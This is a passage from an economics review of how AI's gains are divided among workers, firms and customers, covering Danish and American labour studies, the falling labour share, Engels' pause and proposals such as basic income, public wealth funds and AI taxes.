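Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in how the earnings or hours of chatbot users and similar non-users changed in the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Users did earn more than non-users, by about 9 percent if their employers encouraged chatbots and about 4 percent otherwise, but they already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. About 98 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

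Employers may still have passed on some of the gains. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at only 3 percent. The later version would probably have detected a 3 percent rise in pay, which would mean employers had passed on the full saving, but it cannot rule out a 1.5 percent rise, which would mean they had passed on half.

Even people who said that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day did not see their pay rise faster than other people's. They may have overestimated the time they saved, as people in some experiments do. They may also value easier or more interesting work enough to accept the same pay for it.

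Very little of the saved time became free time. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent it on other tasks, about 30 percent said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. Some of the new work exists only because of AI. Checking AI's output and making sure its use follows the rules made up 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks workers described. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still had extra work because of chatbots, mostly from dealing with pupils who used them.

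Employers got more work for the same pay, but we can't tell whether this raised profits or lowered prices, because the study's financial records for the firms end in 2022.

Chatbot users who had moved to a new occupation did see their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, and they tended to move into better-paid jobs where chatbots were more useful. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people enter occupations they would otherwise lack the expertise for. But the evidence that chatbots raised their pay is weak, because the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in their occupation, and people who change jobs often get a rise with or without AI.

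The study's main limitation is that its records end in December 2024, before companies began widely using AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both equally, such as a general fall in accountants' fees. Humlum and Vestergaard consider this unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations continued to account for a fifth of the country's hours and earnings.

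### American workers' falling share

In the United States, workers' share of income fell to 53.7 percent in the first three months of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. It averaged 61.7 percent in the 1990s (S&P Global, 2026). At that share, workers would now receive about 15 percent more from the same output.

Most of the fall in labor's share of income came too early for AI to have caused it. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes large drops in the 2000s and another sharp one after the pandemic. It finds that the latest fall resembles earlier ones in how it follows the business cycle and in how much of it comes from activity shifting between parts of the economy. A JPMorgan economist calculated that returns on capital also jumped between the years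 before the pandemic and the years after it (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). According to a September 2026 *Fortune* headline, labor's share reached its record low before the AI boom had begun (Roytburg, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, 2026).

AI could still be adding to the fall in workers' share of income. Economist Jared Bernstein, who writes the newsletter econjared, points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that this share has been shrinking even though unemployment is low, which usually helps workers bargain for more. But a national average can't show whether AI is one of the causes.

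### Missing office jobs

White-collar hiring figures seem more consistent with an effect of AI. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the report's explanation that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

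White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Those figures are counts, but the 1.5 million shortfall is measured against where employment would be if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, and it depends heavily on those dates. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, extends the trend from 2015 to 2019 instead and finds a shortfall twice as large.

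The researchers suggest AI as a cause, but say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. They report that advertisements for entry-level jobs were 3 to 8 percent below their recent average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged across the wider economy. That supports the AI explanation, although technology and finance, which use a lot of AI, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

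Meanwhile, the output of these industries has kept growing. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that they produce more than 40 percent of American GDP with about 20 percent of the workers, and that their employment had fallen 1.9 percent from its 2022 peak. Growing output from fewer workers is consistent with AI replacing labour, but also with companies that hired too many people no longer hiring.

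### Young workers lose jobs before they lose pay

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to compare people of the same age in different jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the least exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed ones, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap.

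The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is largest where workers use AI to do a task for them. Where AI mostly assists people, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly changed. If AI is responsible, it has mostly hurt people who weren't hired, so surveys of current workers' wages would miss most of the harm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before most people used generative AI, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But it kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies.

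The Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, which is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. The early-career share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and by the study's estimate chatbot adoption could account for at most 0.14 of that. But in American research described in the literature review *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that companies adopting AI cut back on hiring juniors relative to seniors. However, they had to use job advertisements to infer which companies had adopted AI, while the Danish study surveyed workers directly.

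Employers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. Such a company might not be using AI much yet, so the Danish method would not count it as an adopter. The American data are also 18 months more recent, and the gap widened during that time. AI has probably made it harder to start a career in some occupations, but nobody has yet measured how much harder. There is much less reason to think it has reduced employment overall, and Barr found little evidence of economy-wide job losses in July 2026.

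### Large firms and AI companies

When employers keep the gains from AI, some get much more than others. Tania Babina and colleagues found that American companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. Marciniak notes that these gains went mainly to larger firms, and that industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues studied the period before chatbots, when a company usually needed its own data and specialists to use AI. A small firm can now subscribe to the same chatbot as a large one. In the Danish survey, large and small companies were equally likely to encourage staff to use chatbots, but larger companies were more likely to buy business versions.

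Far fewer companies sell AI than use it. Barr explains that developers with more data and computing power can build better models, and that a good model helps its owner develop the next one. A small number of companies could therefore pull further ahead, and most of the profit would go to their owners. Few American families own many shares, so most would gain little from higher profits.

Barr presents this as one possible future. In another, competition makes AI a cheap commodity, and new companies can get it as easily as the largest ones.

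### How much do customers get?

History suggests that most of the gains are likely to go to customers. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest, mainly through lower prices.

Nordhaus explained this with two estimates. Innovators keep about 7 percent of an innovation's value at first, and their share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals copy them or produce something better. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society. In a simple version of the calculation, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year and $5.60 in the second. Over 15 years, the innovator's total is about $34 out of $1,500, or 2.3 percent.

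These estimates are economy-wide averages that Nordhaus calculated from data on productivity, prices and profits, without tracking individual inventions. They also include advances that nobody owned, such as better ways of organising a factory.

Generative AI has followed the pattern so far. Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. Based on that average and about 82 million users, they estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main AI companies. Stanford University's AI Index estimated the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

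These figures may overstate the benefit to users as a group. A student might want a lot of money to give up ChatGPT while her classmates keep it, but much less if they all had to stop, because she uses it partly to keep up with them.

The surplus is also small compared with the changes in workers' share of income. If AI eventually moved one percent of American GDP from workers to owners, workers as a group would lose about $290 billion a year at 2024 GDP, three times the estimated surplus that free chatbots gave everyone that year.

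### Why AI could be different

Nordhaus's result depends on rivals catching up quickly, but Barr suggests that AI might help its owners stay ahead. In the $100 example, if the innovator's share shrinks by only 5 percent a year, the innovator keeps about 5 percent of the value over 15 years. If it also starts with 30 percent of the value, it keeps more than a fifth over the same period.

Some of the gains could also go to the owners of companies that supply AI developers with chips, electricity and land. These suppliers may charge more because what they sell is scarce, while competition leaves the developers with little profit. Customers would then get less of the gain even though no AI developer had become a monopoly.

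Falling AI prices suggest that competition is passing gains to customers so far. Suppose a customer buys 100 units of AI use at $1 each, and the price falls by 80 percent, as OpenAI's did for one of its models in 2026. If the customer then buys 500 units for the same $100, it saves $80 on the first 100. If the values of the other 400 are spread evenly between 20 cents and $1, they are worth $160 more to the customer than it pays for them. The customer gains $240, while the seller supplies five times as many units for the same revenue.

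The customer in this example could be a law firm, which might not charge its own clients less. An 80 percent fall in the cost of machine translation is bad news for a translator, even if she saves money on every other service that AI makes cheaper. Nordhaus counted the gains to buyers as a group, most of whom still had wages to spend.

### Engels' pause

Workers in Britain may have waited decades to benefit from the Industrial Revolution. In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Allen called this period "Engels' pause" because Friedrich Engels described the misery of English factory workers in 1845, near the end of it. Wages then began to catch up. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

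Allen thinks the way the economy accumulated capital caused both the pause and its end. The new factories, canals and machines needed so much investment that owners of capital could earn high returns, and profits took a larger share of income. The owners invested much of their profit, and once there was enough machinery for each worker, wages rose with productivity.

This worked because the machines needed people to run them. Allen's model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, so capital could hardly replace labour. If AI can replace people easily enough that the elasticity is above 1, the kind of investment that ended the pause in Britain would instead shrink workers' share of income.

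Historians have argued about British living standards since Engels's time, partly because good records of prices and rents are scarce. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded in 1983 that real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998, Charles Feinstein calculated a much smaller rise, and Allen relied on his figures. Gregory Clark later found faster growth than Feinstein, and Allen replied that the difference came largely from how Clark measured prices.

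Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf questioned the use of daily wages. They looked at men hired by the year and found that annual incomes had been growing since the seventeenth century, mainly because people worked more days. If they are right, workers' incomes did better than Allen's figures suggest, but some of the improvement came from families giving up free time.

Nicholas Crafts raised a different objection in a paper published shortly before his death in 2023. He found that workers' share of national income hardly changed during the Industrial Revolution. Their wages kept up with the value of what they produced, but the things they bought did not become cheaper as quickly as the things they made.

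For example, suppose a weaver produces twice as much cloth as before, the price of cloth halves, and his pay stays the same. He still gets the same share of the cloth's value. But if he spends a tenth of his pay on cloth and the rest on food and rent, whose prices have not changed, his family is only about 5 percent better off. On this account, most of the gains went to people who bought a lot of cloth, many of them abroad, rather than to factory owners at the workers' expense.

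If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is a poor example of machines reducing workers' share of income, but it closely resembles the earlier example of a household that spends much of its income on rent and gains little when AI makes other things cheaper.

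## How could the income and ownership of AI be shared?

If AI needs few workers, people who own no shares may gain little unless a company or a government chooses to pass something on.

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital that earns the income. Philanthropy would give them the least, and universal basic capital the most.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the capital | What a household gets |
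|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Companies and rich people who choose to give | The donors, until they give it away | Whatever the donors decide, often through charities |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers | The same people as before | A regular cheque, the same for everyone |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | The state | A yearly dividend or better public services |
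| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Each person | The returns on their own shares |

Universal basic services are like universal basic income in that taxpayers fund them and ownership doesn't change, but people get free housing, food or transport instead of cash.

### Gifts and promises

Philanthropy needs no new law, so it can start quickly. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026), far more than the 10 percent Scott Alexander mentioned for Dario Amodei. The company also runs Claude Corps, a fellowship that pays people to work at nonprofits. It gives at least 400 host organisations free use of Claude and $10,000 each, or about $4 million in total.

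In October 2026 Anthropic pledged at least 5 percent of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes as a new entity within the company. Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while opinion was turning against AI. The board could add another 2 percent of shares for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a base level. Anthropic says the fund and the company's earlier pledges would together commit about a fifth of its shares to public benefit.

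The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. A 5 percent stake would be worth $87.5 billion, or about $257 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, which a well-invested fund can usually sustain, each person would get about $10 a year.

Nobody has said that Anthropic's planned fund will pay individuals, and $87.5 billion could do a great deal of good if it went to a few causes. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), when Anthropic announced the plan, it still needed its stockholders' approval and had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The plan has the usual weakness of philanthropy, which is that donors choose the causes and the people meant to benefit have no claim if the donors choose badly.

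A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) lists such clauses among the measures worth taking before AI transforms the economy. If a company promised a fifth of any yearly profit above $500 billion and later earned $1 trillion in a year, it would give away $100 billion, or $294 for each American or about $12 for each person in the world. If AI proved less profitable and the company never earned more than $500 billion in a year, it would give nothing.

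A promise to share windfall profits is easiest to get from a company early, while such profits still seem unlikely and it expects to give up little by signing. The company can easily weaken the promise later, because it influences what counts as profit. For example, a company that spends an extra $500 billion on data centres might show no windfall for years. A pledge of shares avoids this problem, since shares have value even when the company reports a loss.

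### Cash or free services

Governments can reach everyone, but at a much higher cost. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year is slightly below the American poverty line for a single person. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, calculate that it would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

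That total overstates how much money would move from some people to others. Someone who receives $15,000 and pays $15,000 more in tax is neither richer nor poorer, but the payment counts towards the total. The government would still have to collect the tax, though, and higher rates could discourage work and investment.

A government could save money by ending other benefits, but many poorer people would be worse off. The average American retirement benefit is more than $22,500, so replacing it with the basic income would cut the average retired person's payment by over a third. Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that basic income would send a much larger share of the money to people who are not old, disabled or raising children.

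A fixed cash payment shrinks relative to average income as the economy grows. If average income rises by 8 percent a year, the payment's ratio to average income falls by more than half in ten years. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka therefore want the payment to rise with income from capital (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026). They expect owners of capital to lobby against this.

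Universal basic services would help with costs that cash payments may push up, such as rent. The household in the earlier example, whose whole pay rise went to its landlord, could have lost a basic income the same way, since everyone looking for a flat would have more to offer. A state that built flats and let them at low rents would protect its tenants from this, but it would need land and builders. The state would also decide what people got, so a family that needed a car more than a free bus pass would be better off with the money.

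Trammell and Ho note that few people in the debate over AI propose limiting support to a list of necessities. AI may make some of these necessities, such as tutoring and legal advice, very cheap for a state to provide. Housing and food would remain expensive, and even the Nordic countries do not provide them to everyone.

### A fund that owns half of the AI companies

A public wealth fund gives the state shares in companies, along with the dividends and votes that come with them. Trammell and Ho see two advantages over taxing companies to fund a basic income. The state can influence a company as a shareholder as well as through legislation, and it keeps receiving dividends if the company moves abroad. Alaska pays the returns from its fund to residents in cash, while Norway uses its fund to help pay for public services.

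The most ambitious American plan is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth should benefit humanity. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar argument from shared knowledge.

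His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, of 50 percent of the stock of the largest AI companies. A company with 100 million shares could pay without spending any cash by issuing another 100 million to the fund, which would halve each existing shareholder's stake. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, the tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots. A company with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received a stake only in the AI part.

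The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that a 5 percent yearly dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would manage the fund and vote its shares.

The table compares the plans at a payout of 4 percent and shows how large a fund would have to be to pay every American $15,000 a year.

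| Fund | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, 5% of the company | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
| All of Anthropic's pledges, about 20% | $350 billion | $1,029 | $41 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |
| A fund that could pay $15,000 each | $127.5 trillion | $375,000 | $15,000 |
| Norway's fund | Over $2 trillion | Over $390,000 | Over $15,600 |

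Norway's fund could pay a basic income because it is very large and Norway has fewer than six million people. The AI companies would have to become about 18 times as valuable before a half stake in them could do the same for Americans. At 20 percent annual growth, that would take about 16 years.

The fund may also struggle to pay its dividend. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions of their investors' money. Companies in that position rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, it would have fewer than half left after 14 years.

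Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but a family that relied on the dividend would still receive less money.

### Other governments and companies consider public stakes

Donald Trump has also shown interest in a public stake in AI. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and promised that the public would become very rich. In 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. His administration has since acquired stakes in more than two dozen companies, including a 10 percent stake in the chip maker Intel that it demanded in return for a grant. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) report that the Intel stake is now worth five times what the government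 paid. They support public ownership but object that the administration made these deals with little or no public debate.

OpenAI has also proposed sharing the gains. In a 2026 policy paper, the company suggested higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven" returns (quoted in Jackson and Kanik, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026). In April 2026 Sam Altman called for robot taxes and a national wealth fund, according to *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. OpenAI would have to pay some of these taxes, but a company that shapes the tax rules early may also end up with milder ones.

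In *A Piece of the Machine*, the Labour member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a different bargain for Britain, in which a National AI Dividend Fund would take a share of a company's profit when public money, infrastructure or data helped produce it. Electricity is his clearest example. In July 2026 the energy regulator said that 315 data-centre projects had applied to connect to the grid, and companies such as Microsoft have been offered connection dates as late as 2033. A company might willingly give up some shares to connect years earlier.

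This is a trade, so it is less likely than a tax to frighten investors away, but it would raise much less because the government could ask for no more than its help was worth. Faster connections for data centres could mean longer waits for others, such as housing developers, and any assessment of the fund would have to count those delays against it.

### Shares that people hold themselves

Under universal basic capital, each person would own shares directly rather than through a state fund. People could vote as shareholders and would keep receiving dividends wherever the company moved. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Mark Garman in which large companies would transfer part of their market value to a public fund that issued everyone an equal number of "supershares".

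Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might give people shares instead of money they could use to buy shares. People may save too little or invest badly, particularly if they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, so each person's shares also benefit other people. And the state may be able to invest more cheaply, or in private companies that small investors can't reach.

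Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that private companies held 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. A scheme that bought shares in AI companies only after they listed on the stock market would miss much of their early growth.

The main danger of giving people shares is that they sell them. Suppose everyone receives $20,000 in shares, and a tenant who is behind on the rent sells hers to a richer investor. The money helps her once, but she loses the income from the shares, and if enough people do the same, ownership becomes as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues therefore think people should not be able to transfer their holdings. But shares that nobody can sell, borrow against or leave to their children feel much less like property. Dynan and colleagues suggest intermediate designs, such as accounts that people could draw on in old age or after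 certain life events.

CSIS proposes other ways to spread ownership. It would require new companies that receive federal support and rely heavily on AI to give their workers shares, and it would give people a right to some of the value of their personal data. It also suggests that companies building data centres set aside some computing power for local schools and businesses. Worker shares would not benefit people outside those companies, and one person's data is hard to price. If a company paid 340 million Americans a total of $10 billion a year for their data, each would get about $29.

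### Taxing consumption first and AI capital later

Most of these plans need tax revenue, and AI could shrink wages, the income that governments tax most. If workers receive 60 of an economy's output of 100, a one-third tax on wages raises 20. If output rises to 150 and workers receive 10, a one-half tax on wages raises only 5.

Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to need different taxes at two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still consume most of the output, so they recommend relying mainly on taxes on consumption. These taxes fall on existing wealth when people spend it, and they don't reduce the return on saving. With a 25 percent sales tax, for example, someone with $125 can buy $100 of goods today, or invest the money at 5 percent and buy $105 of goods next year, so saving still earns them 5 percent. If the government taxed their investment income at 20 percent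 instead, saving would earn them only 4 percent.

A sales tax takes a larger share of poorer people's income because they spend more of what they earn. An equal payment to everyone can more than make up for this. With a 25% tax, a household that buys $20,000 of goods pays $5,000, and one that buys $200,000 pays $50,000. Splitting the total equally gives each household $27,500, which leaves the first $22,500 better off. The tax collects little from a billionaire who spends almost nothing and keeps the rest invested.

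Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when a family buys them but not when a law firm uses them to serve its clients. A tax on chips or robots would discourage investment, so at this stage they would use one only if consumption taxes fell short.

In the second stage, AI systems use much of the output for their own purposes, such as building more data centres, which a tax on human consumption does not cover. Korinek and Lockwood treat AI capital like a fish stock, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest model, the best share of this capital to take each year equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent.

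Suppose AI capital starts at 100 and grows to 120 in a year. Taking 4 percent of that gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow. Under a different assumption about how much people value extra consumption as they get richer, the best rate is about 11 percent. People then get about 12.7 in the first year, but the remaining capital grows half as fast. After about 14 years, they receive less each year than they would have at the lower rate. The best rate therefore depends heavily on what people want from the future. The calculation also assumes that governments can still tax AI systems that control most of the economy.

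### Taxing AI software or the machines it runs on

Growiec and colleagues compare policies at three degrees of automation. In the first, AI is a tool that people use. In the second, it does some essential tasks alone, and in the third it does all of them. All three require physical capital, such as chips and robots.

In the first two cases, people remain the bottleneck, so workers keep a substantial share of income and inequality eventually falls towards its earlier level. In the third, machines are the bottleneck, because developers can copy software almost for free but each copy needs hardware to run on. The share of income going to owners of physical capital then approaches 100 percent.

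| Policy | Does it change who owns capital? | Does it reduce income inequality in the long run? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out as basic income | No | Yes |
| Sale of permits to build robots and computers, paid out as basic income | No | Yes |
| Tax on energy or land, paid out as basic income | No | Yes, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | No | Yes, but less reliably |
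| Tax on tokens, paid out as basic income | No | No |

The token tax eventually fails because the income it taxes shrinks to almost nothing as a share of the economy, but it could still help for some years. If the price of AI use falls by 80 percent and customers use five times as much, a 10 percent tax raises the same revenue as before. If they only double their use, it raises 60 percent less.

Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how people and companies would react, so their model can rank policies but can't predict how much inequality each would remove. They also say that basic income has no effect on inequality by itself and that the effect depends entirely on which tax funds it. The choice of tax certainly matters, but the first claim comes from how they measure inequality. If one person has 10 and another has 30, giving each of them 10 leaves the gap at 20 but reduces the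 ratio between them from three to two, which is an improvement by Atkinson's measure.

### Taxing the people who gain from building AI

Jackson and Kanik ask who should compensate the workers AI replaces. In their model, AI is the product of labour. Pay rises faster than GDP for engineers and others who build AI, falls for workers AI can replace, and rises in line with GDP for people in other jobs, such as nurses.

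The right tax on AI's builders depends on the aim. The table uses invented figures for an economy with equal numbers of builders and replaceable workers.

| | Before AI | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of replaceable workers | 100 | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| Pay of AI's builders | 200 | 210 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Tax on builders that keeps the others at 100 | 0% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Tax on builders that keeps the others' share at a third | 0% | 3% | 16% | 29% |

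The tax needed to keep replaceable workers from becoming poorer rises at first, then falls because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the losses. The tax needed to share the gains equally keeps rising. If a government promises only that nobody will lose, its policy may therefore get cheaper just as the gap between the two groups becomes enormous.

Jackson and Kanik also consider an AI monopoly, which would charge more and so slow the spread of AI. At first, even a heavy tax on its profits would not cover the losses of replaceable workers, so the builders would have to pay as well. Later, a profit tax alone would be enough. This is a reason not to rely on windfall clauses or profit-sharing for help in the early years.

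The model assumes that people work just as much whatever their tax rate, which makes redistribution look easier than it is. It also leaves out the owners of data centres and chips. With competition, all the income goes to workers of one kind or another, so the model is of little use for studying the shift from wages to capital that worries the other writers.

### Would faster growth pay for the sharing?

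Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI would change the American federal budget if Congress kept its current policies. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in thirty years.

In the first scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth in most of the economy, and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, GDP is 16 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and debt is 39 percentage points lower, at 136 percent of GDP. In the second, all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people, who pay higher tax rates, and debt is 49 points lower. The third adds job losses that leave about 2 percent fewer people in work. In the fourth, the gain in productivity growth is twice as large, but 6 percent of workers lose their jobs for good and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest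 fifth.

GDP is 35 percent higher in the fourth scenario, yet debt is again only 49 points lower. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about 15 percent of the extra income from capital, compared with 25.9 percent of the richest fifth's income overall. If the richest fifth earned the extra income partly as wages, debt would be 94 points lower. The way American law taxes capital therefore eliminates nearly half of the potential reduction in debt.

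Even the smaller improvements may not happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security payments to people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Growth would reduce the debt mainly because pensioners and public services fell behind everyone else, so the gains would not be broadly shared.

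A basic income of $15,000 would cost about 17 percent of GDP today. If it grew at the rate Dynan and colleagues expect the economy to grow without AI, it would take about half of the extra output in the fourth scenario. A 15 percent tax on that extra output would raise less than a third of the money needed.

Capital income is the obvious source of more tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues mention options that need no new kind of tax, such as raising the corporate rate and ending the rule that wipes out tax on an investment's past gains when its owner dies. They think public ownership could be more durable than higher taxes, since a narrow majority in Congress could cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away shares. As a shareholder, the public would also receive part of any gain from companies reducing their tax bills.

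### What do people want?

Few people in Britain expect to share in the gains from AI without a change of policy. In a May 2026 poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London, reported by Byrne, 65 percent of the public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent thought they would be shared fairly.

Americans disagree about how people should get an income if robots and AI did almost all paid work. In a 2025 survey of 12,000 people described by Dynan and colleagues, 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job, 31 percent preferred a monthly payment to every adult, 24 percent weren't sure, and 6 percent wanted no general help from the government. About 70 percent therefore supported one of the two large programmes, although the question didn't mention what either would cost.

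Dynan and colleagues think that personal care for older people and children would suit a public jobs programme best. Many of these jobs need little training or equipment, and many families will want more care than they can afford. Politicians may find public ownership easier to defend than welfare payments, because people might see a dividend as income from something they own. Sanders, Trump and OpenAI have all shown interest in a public stake at the same time, which fits this explanation, but Newsday's report on the range of supporters covered public figures, not voters.

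### A government that owns what it regulates

A government that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever its rules reduced the industry's profits. If Sanders's fund paid each person $1,000 a year, a safety rule that cut AI companies' profits and dividends by a tenth would cost every voter $100 a year. Voters would notice that loss more easily than a small reduction in the risk of an accident. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may welcome a national fund because it could protect them from regulation and competition.

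One option is a passive fund that holds shares in thousands of companies and leaves decisions about running them to others. Norway's fund owns more than 2 percent of all European shares, but it invests around the world, so what Norwegians receive does not depend on the profits of a single industry. Dynan and colleagues warn that a future government could weaken the rules that keep a fund passive.

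Sanders's commission would instead use its votes to block company decisions that hurt the public, and he says that people must be able to slow AI down. Wilkins and Tucker also value the influence that public ownership brings, and argue that public stakes in European companies such as Volkswagen have helped limit the offshoring of jobs. An active fund could impose safety measures faster than a regulator. But the commission would also have to protect the dividend, and its members would owe their jobs to the president and Congress. A fund that draws on many industries to pay for services or dividends, alongside a separate regulator, avoids most of this conflict but gives up the influence Sanders wants.

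### Putting the money in one industry

Seven large technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022. A fund that bought only AI shares now might be buying at the top of a boom. If the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 4.5 percent to buy shares that returned 7 percent, it would gain $25 billion a year, or about $74 per person. If the shares fell by 30 percent, it would lose about $880 per person and still owe the debt.

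Borrowing is the main problem in that example. When companies hand over shares, the public can lose the gains but takes on no debt. Concentrating on AI shares can even be useful. Korinek and Lockwood see them as insurance, because they should pay most when AI is replacing workers and governments are losing revenue from taxes on wages. If AI stalls, the shares pay little, but most people still have their jobs.

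The insurance works only if the fund owns the companies that end up with the profits. AI developers could replace millions of workers and still earn little if competition forces their prices down. Growiec and colleagues expect the income to go to the owners of chips and robots, which is a reason for the fund to hold shares in hardware makers, as Sanders's bill proposes, or in every large company.

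### Would companies invest less, or leave?

A tax on the shares of existing companies can discourage investment in new ones, though it can't undo the investments already made. Suppose an investor could put $100 into a new AI company that has a one in ten chance of being worth $1,500 and is otherwise worth nothing. On average, the investment would return $150. If the investor expects the government to take half of every successful company, the average return falls to $75, so the investor keeps the $100.

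Sanders describes his tax as a one-time measure, but a government that had done this once could do it again. Korinek and Lockwood think fear of such expropriation makes taxes on existing capital impractical, even though a tax that surprised everyone would do less damage than a permanent one. They prefer to tax rents, the returns above what an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile. Governments struggle to identify rents, because a very high return may reward an investor for taking a large risk.

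The Center Square reported that critics of the Sanders bill expect it to put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. Once the public owned shares, moving would no longer help a company, because the public would still receive its dividends. But a company could leave before the tax applied, or stay below the $200 million threshold. Garman's plan would base each company's contribution on its U.S. sales, so a company could avoid paying only by giving up its American customers.

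Buying shares at a fair price, or accepting them in exchange for grid connections as Byrne suggests, would deter investors least but also give the public the least in return.

### People in other countries

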